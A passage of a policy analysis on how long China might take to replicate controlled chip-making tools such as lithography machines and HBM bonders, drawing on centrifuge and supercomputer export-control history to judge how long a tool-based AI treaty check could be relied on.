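| Patel | Immersion machines without foreign parts | By 2030 |
| AI Futures Project | Immersion machines in large-scale use at 7 nm | 2032 to 2038 |
| Patel | Working EUV machines, not yet in quantity | By 2030 |
| UBS, reported by TNW | Viable EUV machine | Unlikely before 2036 |
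| AI Futures Project | EUV machines in large-scale use at 5 nm | 2037 to 2044 |

### How much of the disagreement is about milestones

The UBS and AI Futures Project forecasts for immersion machines are several years apart, but they may be compatible because they cover different events. UBS predicts when China will build the machines in volume, and the AI Futures Project predicts when chipmakers will use them at scale for 7-nanometre chips. Those events were years apart for ASML's machines. The NXT:1950i, the first model in what became ASML's main immersion line, shipped in 2009 and could reach 22 nanometres by exposing each layer twice. The machine capable of 7 nanometres followed in 2015, and TSMC began commercial production of 7-nanometre chips in 2018.

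The product-level method also applies to the easier milestone. If China's 2025 prototype matches ASML's position in 2007, a Chinese equivalent of the NXT:1950i is due in 2027. Although the method is supposedly the cautious one, this date is a year before UBS's earliest.

The EUV forecasts are also roughly consistent. UBS placed China where ASML was 15 years before mass production. At ASML's pace, China would reach mass production in 2041, the midpoint of the industry-level range. Patel's date of 2030 is much earlier, but he says ASML needed five to seven years to get from a working machine to mass production in a fab. Adding those years gives 2035 to 2037, close to the AI Futures Project's earliest date. In The Star's *China's EUV goals not likely this decade* (2026), Ahn Jin-ho, a materials scientist at Hanyang University in South Korea, likewise thought a one-off demonstration possible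 but high-volume manufacturing unlikely within ten years.

Forecasts for immersion machines still differ. Patel guesses that China will be building 100 a year from domestic parts in 2030. If so, its chipmakers would probably use many of them for 7-nanometre chips, at least two years before the AI Futures Project's earliest date. A proposal from Chinese academics and toolmaking executives falls between the two. They suggested that the national plan running to 2030 should aim to use domestic equipment for stable production at 14 nanometres and a trial 7-nanometre line. The AI Futures Project infers that large-scale 7-nanometre use would then follow in the early 2030s.

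A secret programme could use a copied machine from around the factory-test milestone. None of these forecasters was trying to date that point, and every forecast in the table except Patel's for EUV concerns something later. Treaty designers who used the dates unchanged would therefore overestimate how long the tool-based check would last.

### Testing the forecasts against events

The EUV prototype that Reuters reported in December 2025 surprised many analysts. The AI Futures Project's forecast came out six months later and used the prototype as an input, so the prototype cannot test the forecast. A better test will be when the prototype produces working chips. The Chinese government wants this to happen by 2028, but people close to the prototype project consider 2030 more realistic.

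The late-2030s forecast could still hold even if China met that schedule. ASML needed two to four years to get from its demonstration machines to a full prototype in 2010. The same interval from 2025 gives 2027 to 2029, with commercial production still about ten years off. Working chips in 2028 would therefore mean that China was keeping pace with ASML, and only a shorter gap between those chips and commercial production would show it moving faster. The Star blurs these two stages by describing the 2028 goal as the start of mass production, whereas Reuters' sources spoke only of working chips on a prototype.

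Immersion machines provide a better test. On July 27, 2026, The Information's *China Begins Mass Production of Homegrown DUV Chip Tools* reported, citing two people familiar with the situation, that a state-backed company in Shanghai had started making them. The next day, Potkin's Reuters report, *China starts production of home-grown immersion DUV chipmaking tools, source says*, cited a single source who identified the company as Shanghai Aishengna Electronic Technology Group. According to the report, the company has registered capital of about $1 billion and has absorbed teams from Yuliangsheng and SMEE. The source said the machine was still far from matching ASML's.

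The AI Futures Project's forecast concerns large-scale use at 7 nanometres and already accounts for Yuliangsheng's aim of mass production as early as 2027. Its earliest date is 2032, not the mid-2030s. Some coverage nevertheless treated the news as a refutation, and ChinaTechNews's *'Mid-2030s at the earliest'* (2026) contrasted first deliveries in 2026 with the month-old forecast. If production began in 2026 with a machine equal to ASML's 2009 model, China would be a year ahead of the assumed path, and the product-level range would move from 2033–2036 to 2032–2035.

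Later reports have confirmed part of the story. DIGITIMES's *China's 28nm DUV lithography enters fab validation* (2026) reported on July 30 that Aishengna had delivered its first five machines, although two days earlier Reuters had described deliveries as still to come. In September the Financial Times found that the machines were being tested at SMIC and on Huawei's own production lines, according to TrendForce's *Huawei Reportedly Backs China’s DUV Drive, with 12 Systems Targeted by End-2026* (2026). The tests used simpler chips than the AI processors China ultimately wants to make with the machines, and SMIC still relied on ASML for production.

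The number of machines is uncertain. The Financial Times' sources expected 12 by the end of 2026 and named Yuliangsheng as the maker, while The Information had reported a plan for five. Aishengna absorbed Yuliangsheng's team and shares its address, so the reports may describe the same machines. None of the companies has confirmed a figure.

The machines are also not fully Chinese. Yuliangsheng reportedly uses projection lenses from the German firm Zeiss. Zeiss says it sells lithography optics only to ASML, but the newspaper's sources suggested that the lenses could have come from the second-hand market. Some prototypes also use foreign light sources. Patel's prediction of a machine without foreign parts by 2030 is therefore still unsettled, but his guess of 100 machines a year does not look absurd. If Aishengna meets its target of 20 machines in 2027, output would have to grow by about 70%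 a year to reach 100 in 2030.

After the July reports, JP Morgan analysts warned that a handful of machines is very different from a fleet that can run thousands of wafers reliably, which is why ASML's investors had little to fear in the short term. A few machines matter more for verification than for investors. Chinese fabs now hold immersion machines that appear in no foreign supplier's sales records, years before any forecast of large-scale use. A treaty that used ASML's sales to bound China's logic-chip production would already need to inspect Aishengna too. The new machines have not been shown to make 7-nanometre chips, so they may add little to secret AI hardware for now.

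In both cases, outsiders also learned of progress late. Engineers on the EUV project worked under false names, and news of the prototype came out most of a year after it was completed. Aishengna had existed for almost three years, without a website, before Reuters named it. The product-level method starts from the best Chinese machine that outsiders know about, so if an unreported machine were two years more advanced, every forecast date would be two years earlier.

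### Where bonders fall

Bonders should be easier to copy than immersion or EUV lithography machines. ASML relies on 5,100 suppliers, and each EUV machine contains more than 100,000 components. An immersion machine costs nearly $90 million, about 70 times the $1.25 million that SemiAnalysis gave for an advanced thermocompression bonder. Price is only a rough guide to difficulty, and the number of companies that have succeeded is a better one. Hanmi, ASMPT and Kulicke & Soffa have all worked out how to make thermocompression bonders, while no company has matched ASML in EUV.

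A Chinese toolmaker trying to copy a bonder also has the advantage of access to the original. In the TechCrunch interview, Fouquet responded to reports that former ASML engineers had reverse-engineered its machines, pointing out that this requires having a machine first. ASML says it has never sold an EUV system to a customer in China. But bonders were still outside the export controls in late 2025, so a Chinese toolmaker could have bought one and taken it apart.

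Chinese firms have done much better with other chip-making equipment than with lithography. In 2021 CSET found serious weaknesses in almost every category of Chinese equipment. China Daily (2026) reported that by February 2026 Chinese suppliers covered nearly every production stage and domestic fabs used their machines widely, except in lithography. China Daily is a state outlet with a reason to flatter the industry, but the experience of the memory maker YMTC supports its account. YMTC bought roughly half of its equipment from American suppliers before US restrictions hit it in 2022. TrendForce reported that four years later it was moving towards fabs built mostly with Chinese tools.

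Even within lithography, packaging has been the easier place to start. SMEE failed to sell its machines for the demanding early stages of chipmaking, but it built a viable business in packaging machines, which it spun off in 2025. Bonders are also packaging tools, and Chinese packaging plants have been willing to buy domestic tools. But SMEE's success does not show that a Chinese bonder would work, because stacking memory requires great precision.

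The best direct evidence is still Naura's statement that customers have begun to adopt its hybrid bonder. CSIS advises caution about Chinese announcements, because firms and local governments gain funding and recognition from good news. Its main example is an electron-beam lithography machine that Hangzhou promoted as a breakthrough, although such machines are too slow for mass production. Naura's claim is more specific because it mentions customers, but the company has not named them or reported a yield.

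### Deriving three to seven years

A reasonable working assumption is that a state with China's industrial base would need three to seven years to build a usable bonder. No published source directly supports this range. Lithography forecasts give longer periods, but for harder machines and later milestones, and the evidence on Chinese bonders includes no dates from which to calculate. The range can still be estimated from how long other Chinese efforts took to reach comparable stages.

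| Effort | Starting point | Stage reached | Years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yuliangsheng's immersion machine | Firm founded, 2022 | Factory tests at SMIC, 2025 | 3 |
| YMTC's shift to Chinese tools | US restrictions, 2022 | Moving to mostly domestic fabs, 2026 | 4 |
| EUV prototype | Government initiative, 2019 | Laboratory prototype, 2025 | 6 |
| SMEE's argon fluoride machine | Firm founded, 2002 | Prototype, 2011; no commercial sales since | 9 |

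We estimate that a new bonder programme would take three to seven years. The lower end is based on Yuliangsheng, which took about three years to put a much more complicated machine into a chipmaker's plant. It had foreign parts, help from SMEE and engineers from Huawei, so three years would be a good result for a new programme, even with an easier machine. The upper end is based on the EUV prototype, the most difficult machine in the industry, which took six years to get working in a laboratory. We add one year for factory trials.

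SMEE's nine years are a warning that a programme can take longer or never deliver. But SMEE's customers could buy better machines from ASML, whereas a government that wanted secret chips could order a plant to use a poor domestic bonder. The table probably omits failures, because outsiders hear about efforts that produce something, and including those failures would lengthen the estimate. It also omits any successful programme that has stayed secret. None of these teams started with nothing, so the intervals are a poor guide for a country without a toolmaking industry, which would need longer.

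A range is of limited use without the probability that the answer falls inside it. The evidence here is thin, so a 50% chance that replication takes 3 to 7 years is easier to defend than an 80% chance. For each of these probabilities, the table gives a survival curve, which shows the chance, year by year, that nobody has yet replicated the tool. Both columns assume that the logarithm of the replication time follows a bell curve, which gives a median of 4.6 years (the square root of 3 × 7) and allows for some programmes taking much longer.

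| Years since the effort began | Not yet replicated, if 3 to 7 years is a 50% range | Not yet replicated, if it is an 80% range |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 91% | 99% |
| 3 | 75% | 90% |
| 4 | 59% | 66% |
| 5 | 44% | 40% |
| 7 | 25% | 10% |
| 10 | 11% | 1% |

Reading "three to seven years" as a 50% range rather than an 80% range changes the forecast little for the fifth year but a great deal for the second and third, when a new treaty would rely most on the check. The chance that a copy exists after two years is 9% with the 50% range, compared with less than 1% with the 80% range. Someone who quotes the forecast without specifying the range could therefore misstate that early risk by a factor of fifteen.

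For China, the count also began before any treaty. Suppose its serious work on stacking equipment began with the American HBM controls of December 2024, two years ago. If no usable copy exists yet, the median time remaining is a little under three years on either reading, which puts the median in the second half of 2029. But Naura's bonder may already be good enough. An inspector who put the chance of that at 20% would have to cut the probability, at every later date, that no usable copy exists by a fifth. The median would then fall to between two and two and a half years from now, in the first half of 2029.

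## What earlier controlled machines show: centrifuges and supercomputers

The estimate of three to seven years rests on a few recent Chinese efforts, most of them unfinished. Two older controls have a longer record. Since around 1960, governments have tried to slow the spread of nuclear weapons partly by restricting gas centrifuges, which enrich uranium. That history shows how quickly small teams built a controlled machine and how long outsiders took to notice. In the 1990s, the United States restricted sales of supercomputers, and its experience shows how a government managed a control that it knew was becoming less effective.

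### Centrifuge programmes in twenty countries

Only 0.7% of natural uranium is uranium-235, the isotope a uranium bomb needs. A gas centrifuge spins uranium in gas form so fast that the heavier molecules collect near the wall, leaving the gas nearer the centre slightly richer in uranium-235. Because one machine enriches the gas so little, a plant pipes many together.

*The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes* (Kemp, 2014) argues that nearly any state can now build the basic centrifuge of the 1960s without foreign help or materials that export controls could stop. Kemp, a nuclear engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and a former State Department adviser, drew on the history of centrifuge development in twenty countries and on once-secret American and British government studies. MIT News' *3 Questions* puts the number of programmes at 21 and adds that the researchers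 interviewed technical directors from nearly a dozen nations, including Pakistan and Iran. A study of programmes leaves out any country that considered the technology and decided it was too hard, so the success rate probably overstates the average state's chance of success.

Fourteen countries acquired centrifuges "using only a minimum of technical and human resources", according to Kemp's article as quoted in Nextgov's *Expert* (2014). In *Rethinking the Prevention of Nuclear Proliferation*, Peter Jenkins, a former British ambassador to the International Atomic Energy Agency, counts 13 of 20 states that acquired them without outside help and writes that several of the others could have.

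In a 2025 lecture at MIT, Kemp put the average time to develop a centrifuge at about 24 months, from nothing to a design ready for use in a plant. This excludes building the plant. The design only has to be good enough to make a bomb, not to sell enrichment at a profit. A secret bonder programme would have to meet a similar standard. Australia's programme was the slowest on record, at about six years. It never employed more than six people, none of whom had worked on enrichment or on high-speed rotating machinery. Kemp compares the engineering to three or four doctoral dissertations.

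Older government documents support the same conclusion. The National Security Archive's *It would "Not be too Difficult" to Build a Secret Plant* (2012) reproduces a 1960 study by Union Carbide, a contractor to the US Atomic Energy Commission. The study estimated that a highly industrial country such as Sweden would need about five years to produce weapons material with centrifuges, an intermediate one such as Brazil 6.5 years, and a non-industrial one such as Egypt eight years, with help. A Union Carbide team of at most 15 people then mastered the centrifuge in 15 months, learned to make every part in-house, and ran a group of connected centrifuges at 80% efficiency.

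The 15 months and the five years measure different things, since the estimate covered the whole route to weapons material. The team also had an unusual head start because it worked from a Soviet design that Gernot Zippe, an Austrian engineer and former prisoner of the Soviets, had just reproduced at the University of Virginia. But a toolmaker that can buy a bonder and take it apart could realistically get a similar head start.

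### Why supply controls stopped binding

By Kemp's account, technology stopped being a real barrier during the 1970s and 1980s. The basic centrifuge was as demanding to build as before, but the engineering it required had gone from state of the art in the 1950s to ordinary, and more and more countries could do it. If the useful version of a machine never changes, a control on it will therefore weaken even if nobody is working to defeat it.

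The wartime plant at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, which used an older method called gaseous diffusion, covered 44 acres and employed 12,000 people. It produced enough uranium for 20 weapons a year, which Kemp says about 2,500 centrifuges in a space the size of a school gymnasium could now match. *Progress in uranium enrichment for weapons* (Milan, 2025) quotes Kemp's estimate that a plant producing enough uranium for one bomb a year could cost as little as $20 million.

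Kemp doesn't propose abolishing the controls. They still hinder high-performance centrifuges and other routes to a bomb, as Nextgov reports, and they make things harder for states that cannot run a research programme well. He gives Libya, and possibly Iraq, as examples. Other states have to spend more time troubleshooting because of the controls.

### Objections to Kemp

Few countries have the bomb, which is surprising if centrifuges are this easy to build. In *Achieving Nuclear Ambitions*, Hymans argues against "proliferation determinism", the belief that getting a bomb is now fairly simple and that new nuclear states are inevitable. The record of whole weapons projects supports his argument. Every dedicated project launched before 1970 succeeded, in about seven years on average. Of the ten launched from 1970 to the early 2010s, only three had succeeded by then, and they took about seventeen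 years.

Much of the explanation is political. In *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation*, Miller (2017) finds that civilian nuclear programmes increase a state's technical capacity but also have political effects that make a weapon less likely. In *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions*, Miller argues that sanctions have failed to halt existing weapons programmes but have deterred other states from starting them. Kemp largely agrees. Italy and Sweden developed centrifuges but did not go on to build weapons, and he thinks most states in that position value their economic and political ties more than a bomb.

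So the small number of nuclear states is weak evidence about how long a centrifuge takes to build. It does suggest that most parties to an AI treaty would never start a secret bonder programme. But that is not evidence that the tool-based check works, because the check is meant to limit what a state could make after deciding to cheat.

The role of foreign help is a more direct challenge. *Gas Centrifuges and Nuclear Proliferation* lists Pakistan, Iraq, Iran and North Korea as states that could not make centrifuges themselves and turned to illicit or questionable purchases abroad. These cases worried governments most, and they resemble a determined cheater more than Australia's six engineers do.

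Yet foreign help may have slowed some states down. Montgomery's *Nonproliferation Implications of the Spread of Emerging Technologies* describes how Pakistan dropped a simple single-rotor machine in favour of stolen plans for a more complex one, which its European designer had already abandoned. The plans were incomplete and partly wrong. Montgomery cites Kemp's estimate that this design took Pakistan six years, while states that developed simple machines themselves took two years on average. Iran and Libya later had the same difficulties after buying from the A.Q. Khan network.

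Montgomery draws a different lesson than Kemp. The tacit knowledge of why a designer chose one material or tolerance over another is hard to transfer, even though drawings and parts are easy to transfer. States with weak industry and poor management are the most likely to buy centrifuge technology, but they may be unable to use it. On this view, the two-year average describes countries that were already good at engineering. Iran's programme dates from 1985, but it did not test a centrifuge of a new design until 2009.

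Both accounts fit the facts, and they have the same implication for bonders. China has working toolmakers, engineers trained on foreign equipment and factories to test in, so the obstacles Montgomery describes would hold it back much less than they held back Libya. Pakistan's experience also suggests that simple, older designs are quicker to build, so a team copying Hanmi's latest bonder could easily take longer than one trying only to match a machine from 2015.

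### How late outsiders noticed

Kemp's lecture compares how long countries took to develop centrifuges with how long foreign intelligence took to detect the programmes. The United States learned of Iran's programme after about six years, and only by watching people connected with it. Libya's went undetected for 16 years and China's for roughly 21. North Korea began work around 1984 and revealed its programme itself 26 years later. American intelligence did not officially conclude that the Soviet Union had centrifuges until 34 years after the first Soviet plant.

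These figures need some care because they count from different starting points, and because a programme that barely moves, as Libya's did for years, leaves little to detect. The United States also sometimes had clues in the meantime. Montgomery notes that North Korea had earlier ordered aluminium tubes whose dimensions suggested centrifuges, a clue that governments could have handled better. In a 1955 CIA report held by the National Security Archive, a returned prisoner described Soviet centrifuge research, and Zippe briefed American officials in 1957. Washington knew about the research but failed for decades to conclude that the Soviets were using centrifuges to enrich uranium. Inspectors who read about Naura's bonder similarly know that the work exists but not what it has achieved.

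Kemp and Montgomery disagree about whether sensors can find a hidden centrifuge plant. Kemp says a centrifuge hall uses about as much power as an office building and gives off no suspicious heat, but Montgomery writes that heat probably helped expose North Korea's covert site at Kangson. Bonders would be even harder to detect by satellite, because they could stand in a packaging plant that already has a legitimate reason to run such machines.

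### Supercomputers and the lower bound of controllability

American controls on computers worked for a long time. The United States and its allies had coordinated restrictions on sales to communist countries since 1949, and *Building on the Basics* (Goodman, Wolcott and Burkhart, 1995) found few cases in which a country of concern covertly obtained and used a powerful Western machine during the Cold War. Personal computers ended this period of success because manufacturers around the world were making millions of them. In January 1985 the Commerce Department gave up restricting models such as the IBM PC-XT, and from then on the rules had to distinguish ordinary computers from supercomputers.

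The performance threshold changed repeatedly. The table lists it in millions of theoretical operations per second (Mtops), except for the 1984 figure, which is in an older, roughly equivalent unit.

| Year | Supercomputer threshold |
|---|---|
| 1984 | 100, alongside a list of named machines |
| 1991 | 195 |
| 1994 | 1,500 |
| 1996 | 2,000 for most exports |

Goodman and colleagues, working at Stanford University under a Commerce Department contract, tried to set this number by a method instead of by bargaining. They started from three premises: some important military problems require powerful computers, some hostile countries are capable of working on those problems, and the computers have features that make control practical. If any premise is false, the control has no purpose or no effect.

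The third premise gives a minimum threshold, the lower bound of controllability, below which no realistic effort by government and industry could keep computers from the countries concerned. The team set it at the level of the most powerful machine that was too widespread to control or that those countries already had. To judge whether a machine was too widespread, they considered its size, how many units existed, how many firms made it, how it reached buyers and how easily a user could add processors. Workstations were hard to control by these criteria. Their makers sold them through dealers and resellers, so often no single company knew where a given unit ended up.

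Military needs set the upper bound. Each military application required a minimum amount of computing power, which tended to fall as software improved. Once the lower bound rose above that minimum, no export rule could prevent the application. A useful threshold therefore had to lie between the two bounds.

In mid-1995 the lower bound was 4,000 to 5,000 Mtops. One cluster of military research applications began at around 7,000, and a second cluster, of military operations such as battlefield surveillance, began at around 10,000. The team expected the lower bound to reach 7,500 by late 1996 or 1997, passing the start of the first cluster within about two years, and to exceed 16,000 before the end of the decade. Steady growth between those two forecasts would have carried it past the start of the second cluster in about 1998.

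Goodman and colleagues concluded that the controls were still viable in the short term but would weaken considerably. They recommended reviewing both bounds at least once a year. Governments had tended to put off reviews until industry pressure became too strong, which left the thresholds out of date. When the study appeared, the official limit of 1,500 Mtops was about a third of the level the team considered controllable.

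The government relaxed the limit in 1996, partly because of this study. In *Export Controls* (1998), Congress's audit agency, the General Accounting Office (GAO), found that the study lacked evidence that worldwide availability or the resources needed for control made powerful computers uncontrollable. GAO also faulted the study for not assessing how countries of concern could use the machines. The first criticism is partly fair, because Goodman and colleagues admitted that "controllability" was a matter of degree and depended on what cost people would tolerate, and they had only about three months for the work.

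But the direction of change was hard to dispute. In 1992 India introduced the Param 8600, which combined 64 commercially available processors, with a peak speed of 1,500 million operations a second. By a rough conversion, that matched the American threshold of 1994. India had begun serious efforts only in the late 1980s and had no chip industry able to supply the processors. The official definition of a high-performance computer eventually had to include "a cluster of easily available, high-end workstations or personal computers", in the words of the Congressional Research Service's *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy*. By February 2000, the president had revised the controls four times in seven years.

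### Foreign availability

American export law included a formal test for whether a control had stopped working. Under the Export Administration Act of 1979 and its later amendments, an item had "foreign availability" if a restricted country could actually get something of comparable quality from non-American sources, including its own producers, in quantities large enough to make the American control ineffective. The Commerce Department could then lift the control. The president could keep it for national security reasons, but only for a limited time, while diplomats tried to persuade the other supplier to impose a control too.

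Washington also recruited the new supplier when Japanese firms became serious competitors in supercomputers in the early 1980s. In 1984 the US and Japanese governments agreed to control supercomputer exports jointly. By 1990 several European companies outside the agreement seemed ready to enter the market, which was one reason the two governments renegotiated it.

Like the foreign availability rule, an AI treaty could set a condition for ending reliance on a control, but it would need a different condition. Foreign availability requires comparable quality and sufficient quantity, which are tests for a product on the market. A few slow bonders that ruin most of their stacks would fail both tests, but could still supply memory for the thousand accelerators that would matter to a treaty. If a treaty clause were modelled on foreign availability, inspectors would keep relying on the check for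 years after it had failed.

A treaty would also have to change the burden of proof. GAO objected that the government had relaxed a control based on a study that lacked evidence of worldwide availability. That objection makes sense for an export restriction, because keeping one a little too long mainly costs companies some sales. In verification, missing evidence is itself the problem, so the check would need to lapse unless inspectors could show that no domestic bonder was in use outside their view.

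### How bonders compare

| | Basic centrifuge | 1990s supercomputer | HBM bonder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to build | About two years on average | About four years for India's Param | Three to seven years (estimate) |
| Surrounding industry | Uranium gas and unsophisticated machine tools | Processors on open sale | Memory dies, logic dies, packaging |
| What the user needs over time | Fixed since the 1960s | Fixed or falling for each application | Roughly fixed for a secret programme |
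| Machines needed | About 125 for one weapon a year | One | One or two |
| Ease of hiding | High | Low for large machines, high for clusters | High |

A bonder is probably harder to build than a basic centrifuge. It has to find each die, place it to within a few micrometres, and heat and press it without cracking it, hundreds of times an hour. Six engineers without relevant experience would be unlikely to build one in six years. In this respect, the centrifuge record is too pessimistic about how long the check could be relied on. But it also makes very confident forecasts harder to defend. Small teams have taken two years on average to build centrifuges, so it seems more sensible to treat "three to seven years" as a 50% range than as an 80% range, which would leave very little chance of a copy within two years.

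The need for a surrounding industry also helps verification in most countries. Kemp's conclusion about centrifuges covers nearly all states because uranium and simple machine tools are widespread, but a home-made bonder is useless without memory dies built for stacking and logic dies to go with them, and very few countries can make either. A treaty could rely on controlled tools for much longer in Brazil or Egypt than in China, which already makes both kinds of die.

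The number of machines needed, however, makes the centrifuge record too hopeful a guide to how long controls on chip-making tools would last. By Kemp's figures, a centrifuge programme needs about 125 working machines for each weapon it makes per year, so it has to master small-scale mass production as well as the design. Japan built a large centrifuge plant, and almost all of it broke down because its engineers had not learned how to make the machines last. But one bonder from the base case could supply memory for 15,000 accelerators a year. Its builders could keep it running by hand, replacing parts as they failed, without ever making a second one.

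The supercomputer precedent seems too pessimistic about controlling the supply of chip-making tools. Supercomputer controls failed because workstation makers sold the essential parts to anyone. By the Stanford team's criteria, bonders for HBM are still easy to control, because few firms make them and few buy them. This could change if chipmakers find that an ordinary die-placing machine, combined with the mass reflow method that SK Hynix uses, can stack memory well enough. Ordinary machines are cheaper and far more common, so bonder controls could then fail for the same reason supercomputer controls did.

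The gradual failure of supercomputer controls is the most misleading part of that precedent. The United States could stop restricting slower machines and keep restricting faster ones, so each change gave up only a little. Raising the limit from 1,500 to 2,000 Mtops, for example, let other countries buy computers a third faster. Inspectors have no similar option with bonders, because a country could break the treaty with a slow one. The first working copy would raise possible secret output from near zero to thousands of accelerators a year.

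Yearly reviews suited supercomputers because makers published each new model's speed and markets took up to two years to mature, so officials could see in advance that the lower bound would rise. They would have no such warning of a bonder built in secret. Under the survival curves for a three-to-seven-year forecast, if no copy exists three years into an effort, the chance that one appears in the next twelve months is between 21% and 27%. If there is still no copy after four years, the chance for the following twelve months is between 25% and 39%. Inspectors who depend on annual reviews could therefore rely for months on a check that had already failed, even if each review was accurate when it was done.

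## What shortens or lengthens the replication time

Replication time depends on government policy as well as on the machine and the engineers copying it, though the survival curves leave policy out. Policy can strengthen or weaken a state's reasons to copy a tool, and it can make the work easier or harder. Export controls have probably affected both China's reasons and the difficulty of its work, and a treaty would too.

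### The argument that controls speed copying

Toolmakers find many of a new machine's faults by running it in a customer's factory, but chipmakers have little reason to allow this while they can buy a better foreign machine. For years, Chinese chipmakers resisted government pressure to buy domestic tools, according to CSIS's *China’s Localization Drive in Semiconductors Gains Impetus from Allied Chip Export Controls*. Before the United States and its allies tightened controls in 2022, Chinese toolmakers had only 10 to 15% of their home market. The tighter controls gave chipmakers their own reason to switch, since any of them might lose access to foreign machines.

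The Decoder reported that Naura has since tested its etching tools on a 7-nanometre line at SMIC. CXMT's factory matters more for bonders. The memory maker has been unable to buy American equipment since January 2025, and American Affairs' *Innovation under Pressure* (2026) calls it "a key incubator" for Chinese toolmakers. As China's leading producer of HBM, CXMT is also the company most likely to test a domestic bonder.

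The Chinese government also protects this market. An unpublished rule requires chipmakers to buy at least half of the equipment for new capacity from domestic suppliers, according to Reuters' *China reportedly mandates 50% domestic equipment rule for chipmakers* (2025). The latest phase of the government's main chip investment fund has about $47 billion to spend.

The best causal evidence comes from an older US export control on China. In 2006 the US government drafted a list of 77 categories of goods with military uses to restrict, then dropped 18 before the rule took effect in 2007. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Export Controls and Innovation in Sanctioned Countries*, compared Chinese firms that had imported the restricted goods with firms that had imported only the dropped ones. Among firms that had imported the restricted goods, total imports of those goods fell by 55% and research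 spending rose by 49%. Chinese suppliers of the restricted goods reacted most strongly, and their patent applications related to those goods more than quadrupled.

A Chinese bonder maker would be in the same position as those suppliers. But a patent doesn't show that a firm can build a working machine. The US government also chose the 18 dropped categories partly on whether China could buy the goods elsewhere, which could itself affect how firms responded. The increase in innovation among importers came mainly from private firms, so it may be a poor guide to a secret state programme.

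*Effects of U.S. Export Controls on Chinese Firms* (Albertson, Howard and Sarzosa, 2026) estimates that adding Chinese firms to the Entity List, the main US trade blacklist, reduced their revenue by 58% and their employment by 33%. Listing did not significantly affect their solvency, so most survived as smaller companies. Several papers it cites found that listed firms also did more research or filed more patents, though studies disagree on this.

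American policy both pushes Chinese chipmakers towards domestic tools and bars most Chinese toolmakers from buying American components. The ban is less effective because allied countries still sell these toolmakers components, as McGuire told Congress in *Protecting the Foundation* (2025).

### The reply that China was already trying

China's plans for self-reliance are older than the controls. CSIS's *The True Impact of Allied Export Controls* traces them to a 2006 science plan and a 2015 roadmap, which called for Chinese production of immersion lithography machines before 2025 and EUV machines before 2030. Naura received $1.3 billion in state support in 2021, a year before the broad American controls. China also came to dominate the production of solar cells and solar manufacturing equipment without pressure from export controls.

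China's progress against its 2015 roadmap does not suggest that controls greatly accelerated the work. The roadmap was written before the controls existed, so a large acceleration might have put China ahead of schedule, but the first reports of immersion machines in production came in July 2026, more than a year after the deadline. This is weak evidence because official targets are often unrealistic.

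Some supporters of controls argue that tighter ones would slow copying. CNAS's *The Export Control Loophole Fueling China's Chip Production* (2025) argues that new restrictions would not change China's aim, because it settled on self-reliance long ago, but would force its limited number of lithography engineers to choose between maintaining old foreign machines and developing new ones. This argument is weaker for bonders, which are simpler and need fewer scarce specialists.

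The memory maker YMTC is evidence for both sides. In 2019 it began a campaign to replace American technology, an effort that occupied more than 800 people full-time at the company and its suppliers. No significant American controls applied to YMTC then, but the United States had cut off the Chinese telecoms firm ZTE from American chips the year before, and YMTC acted because it feared the same treatment. A treaty that gave other countries the power to withhold bonders could therefore prompt copying even if they never used that power.

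CSIS distinguishes the desire to replace foreign tools from the ability to do so. Controls clearly increased the desire, but they also cut Chinese toolmakers off from foreign components and expert help that they could legally buy before October 2022. For bonders, controls probably shorten the replication time overall, because the check fails at around the factory-test milestone and controls have made Chinese factories more open to domestic tools. Although the state could order a factory to try a secret programme's machine, the programme would still benefit from engineers and suppliers who had already been through such tests.

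### What market data can separate

Chinese toolmakers' share of their home market has grown a great deal since 2022, but estimates vary. Yole Group's *China's semiconductor equipment localization enters a new growth phase* puts it at 8% in 2021 and 23.2% in 2025. The Korean newspaper report *中 반도체 공장, 장비 3대 중 1대 '메이드 인 차이나'* (이, 2026) gives a similar share of purchases by value in 2025, but puts the share of machines installed in Chinese fabs at 35%.

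| Year | Chinese toolmakers' share in China | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 8% | Yole Group |
| 2023 | 9.6%, by value | CSIS |
| 2023 | 14% | McGuire |
| 2025 | 23.2% | Yole Group |
| 2025 | 35%, by machines installed | 이 |
| 2030 | 39%, projected | Yole Group |

The trend is uncertain because the two figures for 2023 differ by almost half. McGuire also reports that the share had more than doubled since 2020, so some of the growth probably came before the October 2022 controls.

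The 35% figure probably counts only machines installed in 2025, many of them cheap, rather than every machine in Chinese fabs. TrendForce's *China’s Domestic Chip Equipment Adoption Beats 2025 Target at 35%* (2026) also reports that the figure was 25% a year earlier. If it covered every machine, and the number of machines grew by a fifth in 2025 with none retired, 85% of the new ones would have had to be Chinese. That would be hard to reconcile with a 23% share of spending.

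Revenue data have a similar problem, because some of the growth would have happened without any controls. *China's chip-tool makers are winning share and paying for it in margins* (Hsiao, 2026) reports that nine of China's ten listed toolmakers increased their revenue by between 13.9 and 49.1% in the first half of 2026, but their margins mostly did not keep up. *China's chip equipment makers ride record AI orders into 2027* (Li, 2026) describes demand from memory, logic and packaging plants, with record orders extending into 2027, though slow deliveries of components could hold up sales. *China's chip equipment makers ramp up expansion* (Chen, 2026) attributes the growth to AI investment and new memory factories as well as the replacement of imports. A worldwide shortage of chip-making tools has reportedly also sent Chinese buyers to domestic suppliers.

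Stockpiling also distorts the shares. Chinese chipmakers rushed to buy foreign machines before new restrictions, and their purchases from the five largest foreign toolmakers reached $38 billion in 2024, 66% more than in 2022, according to CNAS. ASML now expects China's share of its revenue to fall to around 20% in 2026, Tom's Hardware reports. If Chinese firms supply $15 billion of a $100 billion market, and foreign sales then fall from $85 billion to $60 billion because buyers have already stockpiled machines, the domestic share rises from 15% to 20% even though Chinese firms' sales haven't grown.

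China's shares of the global market for each type of tool are more informative than its total share. CSET found that its share of etching and cleaning tools rose from under 3% in 2019 to almost 9% in 2024, while its share of bonding tools fell. An update, *Inside Beijing's Chipmaking Offensive, One Year On* (Dohmen and Feldgoise, 2026), put its 2025 share at 10.2% for etching and cleaning tools and only 0.2% for lithography tools. Chinese firms lost share that year in every major category of assembly, test and packaging tool, after gaining over the previous five years in test tools and in advanced packaging tools, a category that excludes bonders.

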